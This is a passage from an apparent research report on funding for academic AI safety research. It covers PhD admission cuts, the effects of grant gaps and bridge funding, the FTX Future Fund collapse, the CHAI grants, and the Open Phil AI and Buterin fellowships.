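| University of Pennsylvania, School of Arts & Sciences | PhD students admitted, 2025 | 217 to 172, or −21% |
| 63 computing departments and schools | New computer science PhD students, 2025 | −15% |
| American physics departments with PhD programs | First-year graduate students, fall 2025 | −8% |
| 55 large research universities | PhD admissions, fall 2026 | −15% |
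| MIT | Graduate admissions, 2026–27 | About −20%, or 500 students |

These declines have causes besides funding. Applications from international students to the 55 universities fell by 21 percent for fall 2026, probably in part because of tighter immigration policy. But applications from American students rose by 3 percent, and the universities still admitted fewer of them. In computing, applications grew strongly between 2022 and 2025, so a lack of applicants can't explain the drop in new students in 2025. Some admitted students may have been unable to get visas.

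Early forecasts were also too pessimistic in at least one field. In April 2025, heads of physics and astronomy departments expected to accept 13 percent fewer PhD students that fall, according to Physics Today. The actual drop in first-year physics students was 8 percent.

The cuts reduce universities' ability to support students who lose their funding, as well as to admit new ones. Universities have used their own bridge funding to keep students whose federal grants ended, and these students now fill places that would have gone to new ones. Physics departments also report having fewer teaching assistantships to offer. One department head told Mulvey and Owens that a 10 percent cut to the teaching budget effectively meant a 10 percent smaller graduate program. The computing departments in CRA's sample had a record 10,056 computer science PhD students in 2025, so more students may need help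 from the same budgets.

The effect on AI safety groups partly has to be inferred. Miller and Smith list AI among the fields in which universities have turned away highly qualified applicants, but they don't give separate figures for AI or for safety research. A private grant could become more valuable to a PI if the department admits students only to groups with money. But a two-year grant would still leave the department to cover the later years of the degree, which it may now be less willing to promise.

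Universities are advertising fewer professorships too. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, counted 865 tenure-track computer science jobs for 2024. The job site Academic Jobs reports 588 for 2026, 32 percent fewer. About 170 of the 2026 jobs (29 percent) were in AI, machine learning or data mining, the highest share on record. An advertisement doesn't always lead to a hire, and the two counts may not be fully comparable. If they are, an AI safety researcher looking for a professorship is in one of the more sought-after fields, but in a much smaller job market.

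While some universities have cut back, the University of Arizona spent its own money to hold PhD admissions steady for fall 2026 and admitted more American students, according to Smith's *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent*, an article from the university's research office. A PI with a short grant may find it easier to hire a student there than at a university that has stopped admitting students without secured funding.

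## What happens when funding lapses, and what can bridge funding do?

Even when a funder renews a grant, the new money may arrive months after the old money runs out. Bridge funding is short-term money that keeps people employed during that gap. The best measurements of the gap's effects come from the NIH's R01 grants, which now usually last four or five years. PIs typically apply to renew them a year or two before they end.

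### What a late renewal does to a lab

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used spending records from 31 universities to follow labs from a year before an R01 expired until a year after. It counted a grant as interrupted if the renewal came more than 30 days late, and compared those labs with ones whose renewals came on time. A little over 20 percent of renewals were late, a few by most of a year. All of the grants in the study were eventually renewed, so it measures the effect of delayed funding rather than lost funding, which would presumably be worse.

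At the lowest point, labs with only one R01 spent 96 percent less than the comparison labs, and their spending took about nine months after the expiry date to catch up. Over the 16 months starting three months before expiry, they spent 52 percent less. In the month after expiry, they paid about 87 percent fewer people from their NIH grants. Labs with several R01s paid about 22 percent fewer people, and their total spending held steady, because a PI with a second grant can move staff onto it.

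A person who disappears from the grant records hasn't necessarily lost a job, because the records leave out the university's own money. The university may be paying a student to teach, for example. But a year after expiry, postdocs linked to a single R01 were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant than postdocs whose labs had no gap. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff.

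Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked the university records to earnings and tax data to find out where these people went, again using the 30-day definition. In labs with one R01, an interruption raised the chance that a worker had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, which implies an increase from about 7.5 to 10.5 percent. About half of the additional people without US jobs appeared to have left the country permanently, and they became far less likely to publish. The effects were larger for students and postdocs. People who stayed and found work earned about 20 percent less than their counterparts in labs without a gap.

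These effects are large for a delay that often lasted only a few months. Yet Tham found no clear change in how many papers the interrupted labs published or how often other scientists cited them. A lab's publication record can recover even if its postdoc has left science, because the professor can write up old data during the gap and hire a new postdoc when the money arrives. Universities may also have filled some of the gaps themselves. The estimates for papers were also too imprecise to rule out a modest loss.

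The NIH doesn't choose at random which renewals to delay, so weaker projects may have waited longer. That could make the delays look more harmful than they were, although the interrupted labs' publications weren't declining beforehand. Some delays had nothing to do with the projects. In the 1996 fiscal year, when the federal government shut down twice, more than 40 percent of renewals came late at the National Cancer Institute, compared with just over 10 percent at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another NIH institute that faced the same shutdowns. The allergy institute says it works hard to issue awards from temporary budgets, so a funder can apparently prevent many gaps by changing its procedures.

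The spending records stop in 2018, and an NIH lab that loses a grant today has fewer chances to replace it. The agency awarded 24 percent fewer R01s in 2025, or 1,319 fewer than expected, according to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

AI safety has no comparable study. A group funded by two-year grants reaches an expiry date at least twice as often as one with an R01, and many such groups probably have only one large grant. Machine learning researchers can find other work more easily than biologists, so fewer should end up unemployed. But more of them could leave during a gap, since a company can hire them before the next grant arrives.

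### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The worst lapse in AI safety funding so far came in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with FTX. The fund had launched that February, and its staff said their main goal for the year was to test new ways to give money away at scale. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It earmarked $30 million for AI safety, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, and its grants included $1.5 million to Cornell University.

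FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and the fund's team resigned, warning grantees that the fund probably couldn't honor its commitments. In a Reuters investigation, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. University projects had received more than $13 million, but only part of this was for AI safety because the fund supported many subjects.

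One of the grantees, Korbinian Kettnaker, had started a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The fund had awarded him $158,000 but hadn't yet paid it. His college gave him until January 31 to find other money. He couldn't find any, so he asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on February 1, less than three months after the bankruptcy.

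Kettnaker's fees were about £27,000 a year and his stipend £18,000. At the exchange rate in Howcroft's article, the grant would have covered about 2.8 years of those costs. He would therefore have needed more funding even if FTX had survived, but he would have had until 2025 to find it.

Researchers who had already received their money might have to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. In February 2023, FTX's new management asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and said it might sue those who didn't. The request didn't mention the Future Fund by name. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with Future Fund grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, and that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand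 by April. FTX had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring a claim.

The University of Toronto decided to return its entire FTX grant, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. Two other Canadian universities wouldn't say whether they still planned to keep theirs. Grantees in this position couldn't safely spend money they had already received, so getting a multi-year grant in advance didn't fully protect them from the funder's failure.

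### The emergency money

Other funders responded within days. On November 13, Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered grants of less than $10,000 through a form that took under ten minutes to complete (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). A grant of that size would have lasted someone with Kettnaker's costs about two months.

Open Philanthropy opened a program for Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism movement. They could apply if the fund had never paid them, or if they wanted to set aside money they had received in case they had to return it. The form asked mainly for their original application, so they didn't have to write a new proposal. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or faster in urgent cases, but warned some decisions might take longer.

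Open Philanthropy did not guarantee funding. Applications had to meet the same standard as any other, although it said it would take the benefits of stability into account. That standard was also rising. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explained that if FTX's money disappeared, more projects would compete for what was left and a smaller share would get funded. By the end of the year, Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value as the stock market fell, according to its co-chief executive, Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

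Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees make career transitions. It listed its grants to organizations separately, so this isn't the program's total, and some of those grants may have gone to universities. For a researcher whose project had lost its only funder, help moving to other work may have been more useful than a few more months on the project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doubled the budgets for its fast grants, with money from Jaan Tallinn. In the comments on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*, one reader understood that SFF was spending part of the next round's money early rather than increasing its total budget. Another pointed out that SFF could fund only charities and projects hosted by charities, so most individuals couldn't apply directly.

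Bridge funders can also run short of money. By July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) was spending about $1 million a month and had $992,871 in reserve. It received about 45 percent of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy. The small funders that a researcher might turn to after losing a large grant therefore depended partly on the same few donors.

### How universities and the NIH bridge a gap

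Many American research universities have a bridge funding program for professors. The terms vary, but a typical program pays for up to a year, with the department sharing the cost, and is open to professors whose grant renewal application is under review or narrowly missed being funded. A dean or research office decides who gets the money. Professors don't normally repay it, though a university may take back any unspent money when the new grant starts.

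A university administrator told Tham that help depended on whether the professor was looking for other grants or could join a colleague's project. The university was more willing to pay for essential supplies, such as the upkeep of live animals, than for people. It might advise a PI in trouble to shrink the lab. Students could then teach or find a new adviser, but postdocs would have to find new jobs.

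This order of priorities makes sense for a university, because it has promised its students a degree, while its postdocs have only a contract. But it does little for a machine learning group, which spends most of its money on salaries and has no lab animals to maintain. If the university paid only for supplies, it would cover the group's computing bill but not its salaries.

The NIH has three main ways to soften a gap, and two of them need no new money:

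- With a no-cost extension, the PI gets an extra year on the old grant, usually only once. In Tham's data, R01s that had run for six years, probably after such an extension, were more likely to suffer an interruption.
- With pre-award spending, the university pays costs from up to 90 days before the new grant starts and charges them to the grant later. The administrator said that PIs used this quite often. The university bears the loss if the award falls through.
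- With an R56 award, an NIH institute gives one or two years of money to a promising R01 application that just missed the cutoff. PIs can't apply for an R56. Institute staff pick from the applications they already have, and the PI uses the time to strengthen the proposal and resubmit it.

Pre-award spending and the R56 both depend on evidence about the next grant, such as an approval or a near miss in a scored competition. AI safety funders rarely publish scores or cutoffs, so a department deciding whether to bridge a rejected applicant usually can't tell how close the application came to being funded.

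### Fast funders in AI safety

SFF has the most detailed system for advances. It makes its main awards in periodic rounds, based on the combined judgments of several evaluators. An applicant who can't wait for the round can receive a "Speculation Grant" first. As of February 2025, about 40 "Speculators" could each approve these grants from an individual budget, typically $400,000. Together they had about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. A single Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the application, though SFF sets no deadline for a decision.

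The grant is an advance that the recipient never has to pay back. If the Speculation Grant was $Y and the later round recommends a total of $Z, SFF pays a further

max(0, Z − Y)

A group that received $50,000 early and then won $120,000 in the round would get another $70,000. If it won only $30,000, it would keep the $50,000 and get nothing more.

The risk falls on the Speculator's future budget. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 gives $50,000 to an institute. The round's evaluators later judge the grant to be worth $33,000 by their measure, and Tallinn chooses to multiply such values by three. SFF adds the resulting $99,000 to the Speculator's remaining $150,000, for a new budget of $249,000. A Speculator whose grants do badly in the round gets less back. This gives Speculators a reason to advance money mostly to groups they expect to win in the round anyway, which is what a bridge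 funder should want.

The other fast funders have simpler arrangements. JueYan Zhang founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill time-sensitive funding gaps. It has raised about $30 million from several donors and has one full-time employee. Manifund, the platform that Austin Chen founded, publishes its proposals and lets "regrantors" make grants independently from their own budgets, sometimes within days. Lightcone Commons combines evaluators' estimates as SFF does, but plans four rounds a year. Its first round closed on August 23, 2026, with recommendations due on October 23.

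| Scheme | What triggers it | Size | Timing | Repayment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH pre-award spending | An expected award | Set by the new budget | Up to 90 days before the start | New grant covers the costs | University |
| NIH R56 | A near miss for an R01 | Varies | Lasts 1–2 years | None | NIH institute |
| SFF Speculation Grant | An application to the next round | Limited by a budget of about $400,000 | A week at the fastest | Deducted from a later award | One Speculator |
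| Tactical Opportunities Fund | A time-sensitive gap | No standard amount published | Designed to be fast | None stated | Fund staff |
| Manifund | A public proposal | Averaged about $26,000 in 2025 | Sometimes days | None for ordinary grants | Individual regrantors |
| Lightcone Commons | A quarterly round | No standard amount published | About two months in the first round | None stated | Several evaluators |

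None of the four AI safety funders advertises a program for university posts. Manifund's small grants suit individuals and new projects. SFF's rules allow charities to apply, which would include many universities, but a PhD student can't apply alone. Any of the four could in principle pay a university to keep a postdoc for six months, but they don't publish enough about what their grants are for to show how often, if ever, this has happened. The clearest record of emergency funding in the field, from 2022, covers help for individuals. A university would also need time to process the grant, which would offset some of the benefit of getting a decision within a week.

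Payment can also be slow after a quick decision. In the 2023 EA Forum thread about longer grants, an applicant to Lightspeed Grants, another program with money from Tallinn, reported getting an answer within a week but still had no check two months later. A commenter suggested bridge loans for people in this position, run as a charity or for a fee that the late funder would pay. A Lightspeed organizer liked the idea and offered to advance money to those who needed it.

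Loans work well when a funder has approved a grant but is slow to pay, because the lender can collect when the money arrives. They are much riskier when the funder hasn't decided. A postdoc who borrows six months' salary and then loses the renewal is left with a debt and no job, so the university or a charity would be a better borrower while the decision is pending.

### A reserve for a five-person group

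The table gives the cost of keeping a postdoc and three PhD students for six months in a hypothetical group whose only grant has ended. It excludes the group's professor, whom the university pays. The first estimate uses the University of Alabama at Birmingham's minimum rates, and the second replaces the student costs with MIT's. Computing is an assumed $3,000 a month.

| Cost for six months | Alabama rates | With MIT's student costs |
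|---|---|---|
| One postdoc | $35,600 | $35,600 |
| Three PhD students | $75,900 | $120,000 |
| Computing | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $129,500 | $173,600 |

The Alabama total is about $21,600 a month. The median lab with one R01 in Tham's study had four people and spent $17,100 a month before overhead, mostly at older prices. An average Manifund grant would fund the Alabama group for about five weeks. One SFF Speculator could cover all six months, but that would take about a third of a typical Speculator's budget.

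These totals apply if the university uses its own money and charges itself no overhead. If an outside funder paid instead and overhead were 50 percent, the Alabama group would need about $180,000.

The group can't easily save this money from a project grant. Funders usually expect grantees to spend a grant by its end date, and the Alignment Project pays in arrears, so there is nothing left over to put aside. A reserve has to come from start-up money, unrestricted gifts or the department.

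A department can hold a smaller reserve than its groups would need separately. Ten such groups would need $1.3 million if each kept its own reserve. If the odds are the same as for the ten students with separate grants, a shared reserve of about $650,000, enough for five groups, would cover every loss about 95 percent of the time. That estimate would not hold if an event like the FTX collapse hit many groups at once.

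A six-month reserve may also be too short. If Lightcone Commons holds a round every three months and takes two months to decide, a group whose grant ends just after a deadline would wait five months for an answer. That leaves one month for the university to receive the money. If the group were rejected and applied again in the next round, the second answer would come after eight months, two months after the reserve ran out. Applying well before the old grant ends avoids most of this wait, but only if a suitable call is open.

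### When no grant follows

A bridge pays off if another grant arrives before the money runs out. How likely that grant has to be depends on what the group would lose without the bridge:

break-even chance = (cost of the bridge − value of the work done meanwhile) ÷ cost of losing the team

Suppose the bridge costs $130,000 and the group does only $65,000 worth of useful work, because some members will be writing applications or looking for jobs. The net cost is then $65,000. Without the bridge, two people would leave, and each would cost $100,000 to replace if a grant came later. The bridge is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a new grant is at least $65,000 ÷ $200,000, or about one in three.

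A group with a 70 percent chance of renewal passes this test easily. A group that relies on a single open call with the Alignment Project's 7.5 percent success rate falls far short, and its funder would do better to spend the money on new projects. But the calculation leaves out the department's promises to students. If they have a firm guarantee, the department has to support them whatever the odds of renewal, and outside bridge funding mainly saves the department money.

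Bridge funding that isn't followed by a new grant can leave people worse off than an early warning would have. A postdoc who stays for an extra six months may miss a season of academic hiring. A student may put off looking for a new adviser until the professors with money have filled their places. The professor might even admit a new student, assuming the group is secure because it has money in its account. The Alignment Project's second round is uncertain and the Future of Life Institute's fellowships are paused, so an AI safety group could use up its bridge funding waiting for a program that doesn't reopen.

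Kettnaker's case shows how little of a PhD bridge funding can cover. Six months of support would have cost about £22,500 and lasted until the end of July 2023, leaving more than three years of his four-year degree unfunded. The money would have helped if a new funder had been close to a decision. Otherwise, he would have faced the same choice that summer, after spending longer on a degree he couldn't finish.

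Funders can avoid some of this harm by telling everyone at the start what the bridge funding is for. If renewal is likely, it can keep the whole group together until then. If no renewal is expected, the same amount might do more good if it supports a student who is six months from finishing and gives the others a few months' pay while they find another adviser or job. A funder could also promise a smaller final payment in the original award, so grantees wouldn't need to find emergency money after a rejection.

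## What has become of the multi-year awards for AI safety academics?

A researcher with five years of funding rarely needs a bridge grant. Since 2016, AI safety funders have made a few awards of that length, first to a research center and then to PhD students. But one of the two main programs that fund PhD students has had no new class since 2022, and the other took no applications in autumn 2026.

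### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, the Berkeley group that later worked with engineers hired by BERI. CHAI's director is Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce such a center without substantial new money, and expected long-term support to help him recruit (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*).

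Open Philanthropy made this commitment without being confident that CHAI would succeed. It estimated a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its own technical advisers at Open Philanthropy. A funder could have tested the center first with a year or two of money, but Russell would then have been asking students to join a center that might close before they graduated.

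The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and hoped to reach about $7 million a year eventually, so CHAI needed other donors from the start. He already had smaller sums for his own research and students, including about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with $11,955,246 over another five years, or about $2.4 million a year. That would pay for about 21 PhD students at MIT's on-campus rate if CHAI spent it on nothing else. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counted 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers in the year to April 2023. The center also added three postdocs and two graduate students that year.

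Even a five-year grant covers a whole five-year PhD only for students who start when the grant does. If one student joins at the start of each year, the grant pays for five years of the first student's degree, four of the second's, and so on down to one year of the fifth's. That is 15 of the 25 years the five students need, or 60 percent. With the same intake, a two-year grant covers 3 of 10 years, or 30 percent. CHAI's renewal mattered because a student who joined in 2019 would otherwise have had only two years of money left.

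The same problem has returned. If the second grant began when the first ended, it ran out around August 2026, but a student who joined in 2023 and takes five years needs support until 2028. Neither Berkeley nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) appears to have announced a third grant for the center.

CHAI is still active, and invited about 250 people to a four-day retreat in June, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). Its students may not have lost anything, because CHAI has other donors and a no-cost extension could have given it more time to spend the second grant.

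### Three-year grants to single professors

Open Philanthropy has also funded Berkeley professors separately. It recommended $775,000 for the lab of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original co-investigators. In May 2025, it recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt, whose lab it had also supported in March 2022. The 2025 money is for computing, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors.)

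Steinhardt's grant averages more than $860,000 a year, but it can't pay a stipend. It gives his students three years of computing, which a teaching assistantship wouldn't provide.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson received a broader grant in the same month. It provides $1.65 million over three years for research at UT Austin on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to compute, according to Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory*. At $550,000 a year, the grant could pay for five students at the Texas rate of about $100,000 each per year. If they enrolled when it began, it would cover the first three years of a five-year PhD.

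Some professors get less than three years of funding. In December 2025, two professors at Waterloo and Carleton, in Canada, won $412,500 over two years from Coefficient Giving, according to University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). These few cases don't show how Coefficient Giving decides how long a grant should last. Steinhardt and Aaronson were both well-known researchers with existing groups, which may have made a longer commitment seem less risky.

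### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

From 2018 to 2022, Open Philanthropy also paid PhD students through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. The last application round, advertised on a machine learning mailing list in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal after that. Each year, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs.

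The money went to a named student, so none of it ran out while a PI waited for the next admissions round. But many fellows got less than five years of funding. The fellowship lasted through the fifth year of the PhD, according to GradFund, a funding advice office at Rutgers University, so a student who won it in the third year got at most three years. Adam Gleave, a CHAI student, was in his fifth year when he joined the 2022 class.

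| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total award | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1.135 million | $162,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2.325 million | $291,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2.3 million | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1.3 million, later $1.0 million | $260,000 at first |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | $1.84 million | $167,000 |

Competition grew quickly. About one applicant in 26 succeeded in 2018, the first year, based on figures in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. The rate fell to about one in 38 in 2020 (Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*) and one in 79 in 2021.

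Five years of the stipend and research money came to $250,000 before tuition. Most classes averaged less than that per fellow, which fits with many fellows having joined partway through a degree. The 2019 class had the highest average, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists several students who were in the first two years of their degrees or hadn't yet started them.

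The 2021 figures changed after the announcement. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists five fellows and $1.3 million. The later version from Open Philanthropy lists four fellows and $1.0 million but still includes five biographies, so one person may have left or declined the money.

The low average for 2022 has another cause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*.

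That class, announced in April 2022, appears to have been the last, though Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have announced the program's end or explained it. In its 2025 call for safety research, Open Philanthropy directed individuals to its career development and transition program and didn't mention the fellowship. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) reports that a year later, a university official presenting Coefficient Giving's AI programs to professors at Ohio State named two that took applications all year: career development and capacity building.

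The career program may have absorbed the fellowship, since PhD support is the main exception to the program's short grants. If so, students can still get money from the same funder, but without a yearly class or a standard five-year offer to compare with a department's.

The fellowship may also have paid for degrees that students would have completed anyway. Bergal's notice welcomed students who already had funding, and fellows studied at places like Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. When a student there wins a fellowship, the adviser or department saves money and can spend it on something unrelated to safety. Open Philanthropy would still have given the student some freedom to choose a topic, and a community of other fellows, which was one of its stated aims. Whether this reasoning influenced its decision is unknown.

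### The Buterin fellowships and their pause

The Future of Life Institute's own fellowships began in 2021 and are named after Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The PhD fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years and can be extended. At American, British and Canadian universities, it also includes a $40,000 annual stipend, and fellows get a $10,000 fund for research costs, according to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*.

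That stipend is well above the British minimum but about $12,000 below what MIT paid research assistants in 2024–25. It was also $40,000 in the 2023 round, so inflation has since reduced its value. Even if a five-year award lasts for the whole PhD, the adviser may still have to find part of the student's pay.

Postdocs have had less certainty. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute offered them three years of funding, subject to a satisfactory progress report each year, according to mmfli's announcement on the EA Forum. This committed only the first year of funding, as in Schmidt Sciences' large projects. The stipend is $80,000 a year, according to the institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, while the minimum salary at Alabama is $56,400.

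The program has been small since its first year. The institute lists eight PhD fellows for 2022, two for each year from 2023 to 2025, and three for 2026. It lists four postdocs, one each for 2022 and 2023 and two for 2024.

Fellows who join certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship must give half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both they and the Future of Life Institute accept. The condition applies to companies that the institute sees as racing to build AI as capable as humans or more so without pushing for strong, binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and believes it is bad for humanity when fellows work for such companies, even on safety.

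Someone earning $400,000 a year would donate $200,000. The pledge sets no end date for the donations, but a fellow who waits two years after the fellowship before joining a company owes nothing. A student who began a five-year fellowship in autumn 2026 could join a company in 2033 without having to donate.

This is a large commitment to ask of a 23-year-old who may not know which companies will exist by then. The institute asks for it because it wants a research community free of financial conflicts of interest. A department can't impose anything like it on students it pays to teach, so some applicants may prefer a shorter or less secure source of money. The condition isn't in the 2023 announcement, and it may not bind the earliest fellows.

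In autumn 2026, the institute took no applications for any of its fellowships, which also include a five-year PhD award in US–China AI governance. According to Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, it is pausing to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction" and has no timeline for a decision. The notice is about new applications, so the three students in the 2026 class should still have funding until 2031. On one-year awards, they would now be waiting for the outcome of the review.

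The two programs gave awards of up to five years to 14 students in 2022 but to only nine in the next four years combined, counting each of the five people who held both fellowships once. Neither program is offering any for autumn 2027. AI safety funders' budgets grew rapidly over the same period, so a shortage of money in the field as a whole can't explain the decline. These numbers leave out PhD students whom Coefficient Giving supports through other routes, such as its career program or the Cambridge studentship.

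### Newer fellowships

The Cooperative AI Foundation launched a PhD fellowship in 2024 that was nearly as generous per year but shorter. In the first round, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition for students who had to pay it. It topped up smaller stipends, so a student who already had $25,000 a year would receive another $15,000. The foundation renewed the money each year for up to three years, or 60 percent of a five-year PhD, if the student kept working on cooperative AI.

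The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 16 fellows from 177 applicants for its 2025 PhD fellowship, according to *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. For 2026, it chose 14 from 240 and narrowed the offer, reserving living expenses for "Scholars" in the top 1 percent of applicants, which means two or three people. Scholars can receive up to $40,000 a year for up to three years, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. The other fellows get budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity.

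The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* keeps the budgets but drops the living stipend. The foundation can support five students at $7,600 a year each for less than one full stipend would cost. Applications close on December 20, 2026.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) runs a fellowship in trustworthy AI and will open applications in early 2027 for a 2027–28 cohort. Applicants need a computing-related PhD from the previous one to three years and some experience in the social sciences, so many technical safety researchers won't qualify.

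### Start-up packages

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy tried to help researchers at a later stage, when they become professors. It offered start-up packages to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job, and encouraged applications from those who might otherwise go into industry.

Such a package could make a candidate more attractive to a department that can't afford to equip another lab. But a department that would have hired the person anyway could reduce its own package by the same amount, so the donor would end up subsidizing the university. The new professor could even end up with less money if the outside grant carried overhead, which the university's own money doesn't.

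The timing of the call made the first effect less likely. American departments usually make faculty offers between late winter and spring. Open Philanthropy accepted applications until April 15 and aimed to decide within about two months, so someone who applied near the deadline might not have heard until June. That would have been too late for the award to help them get the job, though they could still have used the money to build a group.

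Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients of its start-up packages, so it is unclear how many it funded or whether any brought a new safety researcher into a faculty position.

### Chairs and long-lived centers

Canada has a government-backed program that gives AI professors long-term research funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and the federal government appointed or renewed 42 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs in 2026, according to UBC (2026). Three of the new chairs and two of the renewals went to computer scientists at the University of British Columbia.

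A CIFAR chair is closer to a research grant than to a faculty position. Mathias Lécuyer, one of the new holders, had already been at the university since 2021. Another, Serena Wang, was due to start as an assistant professor in 2026, so for her the chair works more like a start-up package. The program covers all of AI and doesn't reserve places for safety researchers, though it includes work close to safety, such as Lécuyer's on auditing AI models and Wang's on evaluating AI systems.

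Canada's dedicated AI safety funding pays for projects rather than chairs. In *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, Brooks (2025) reported the first awards, to ten projects, in June 2025. So a Canadian safety researcher who wants long-term support has to compete for a chair with researchers from every other branch of AI.

In Britain, the Leverhulme Trust gave about £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened at Cambridge in 2016. On that ten-year schedule, the original money would also run out around 2026. The center studies AI's effects on society broadly, and safety is only part of its work. By the same calculation as for CHAI, if five-year PhD students join at the start of each year, a ten-year grant covers 80 percent of the years they need, compared with 60 percent for a five-year grant.

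Universities are still opening AI safety centers. UC San Diego launched one in October 2026 to study the alignment, evaluation and human oversight of AI agents (Tiffany Fox, *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*). A new center doesn't necessarily bring new posts, because a university can staff one with professors it already employs.

Donors to AI safety have funded centers, students and research expenses much more visibly than professorships. An endowed chair would last longer than any of these awards, but a donor who expects AI to change the world within a decade has little reason to pay for one.

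### Where the alumni went

CHAI (2021) listed five people who were moving to new roles, and Russell's 2023 report listed four recent PhD graduates. Three of the nine became professors, at MIT, Oregon State and Carnegie Mellon. Three joined companies (Cruise, Google Research and DeepMind), one took a postdoc at Berkeley, and one started a master's degree. The ninth, Gleave, went to FAR.AI, a new AI safety research organization.

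These careers show that a long-lived center can train future supervisors, and each new professor may train students for decades. But successful alumni don't always stay in universities. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025 alone, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), while CHAI's two grants from Open Philanthropy totaled $17.5 million over ten years.

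It is harder to tell which funder deserves the credit. At least five of the eleven Open Phil fellows in 2022 had a connection to CHAI. Gleave was a student there, Russell advised another fellow, and three had worked or interned there. Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, is an alumna of both the Open Phil and Buterin programs. If each program counted its own successes, several people would be counted two or three times.

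Published work has the same problem. The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers as results of its PhD fellowship, and 11 of them are listed under Jin's lab. Another is a 2023 survey that Yawen Duan co-wrote. Duan is in the class of 2026, so the fellowship probably didn't pay for it.

Alumni careers also can't show what the money changed, because there is no comparison group. Open Philanthropy picked its 2021 fellows from the top 1 or 2 percent of applicants, and people that strong would often have found good jobs without a fellowship. The case that funding made a difference is somewhat better for CHAI, because Open Philanthropy had reason to think the center wouldn't exist without a large grant. But Russell already had students and some money for them, so part of the work would probably have gone ahead without the grant.

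The Buterin pledge will complicate any future comparison. If few fellows join AI companies, that could be because five years of secure funding gave them time to build an academic career. It could also be because joining would cost them half their pay, or because people who wanted those jobs never applied for the fellowship.

The best available comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed an award, since the funders know who they were, but the groups would be small. The Open Phil fellowship only ever named 41 people. If half of the near misses were still doing safety research ten years later, a study with 41 people in each group would reliably detect a difference only if about 80 percent of the fellows were still doing it. A fellowship that raised the share from 50 to 60 percent might be well worth its cost, but a study of this size would probably miss the effect.

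## How could longer or renewable awards be designed?

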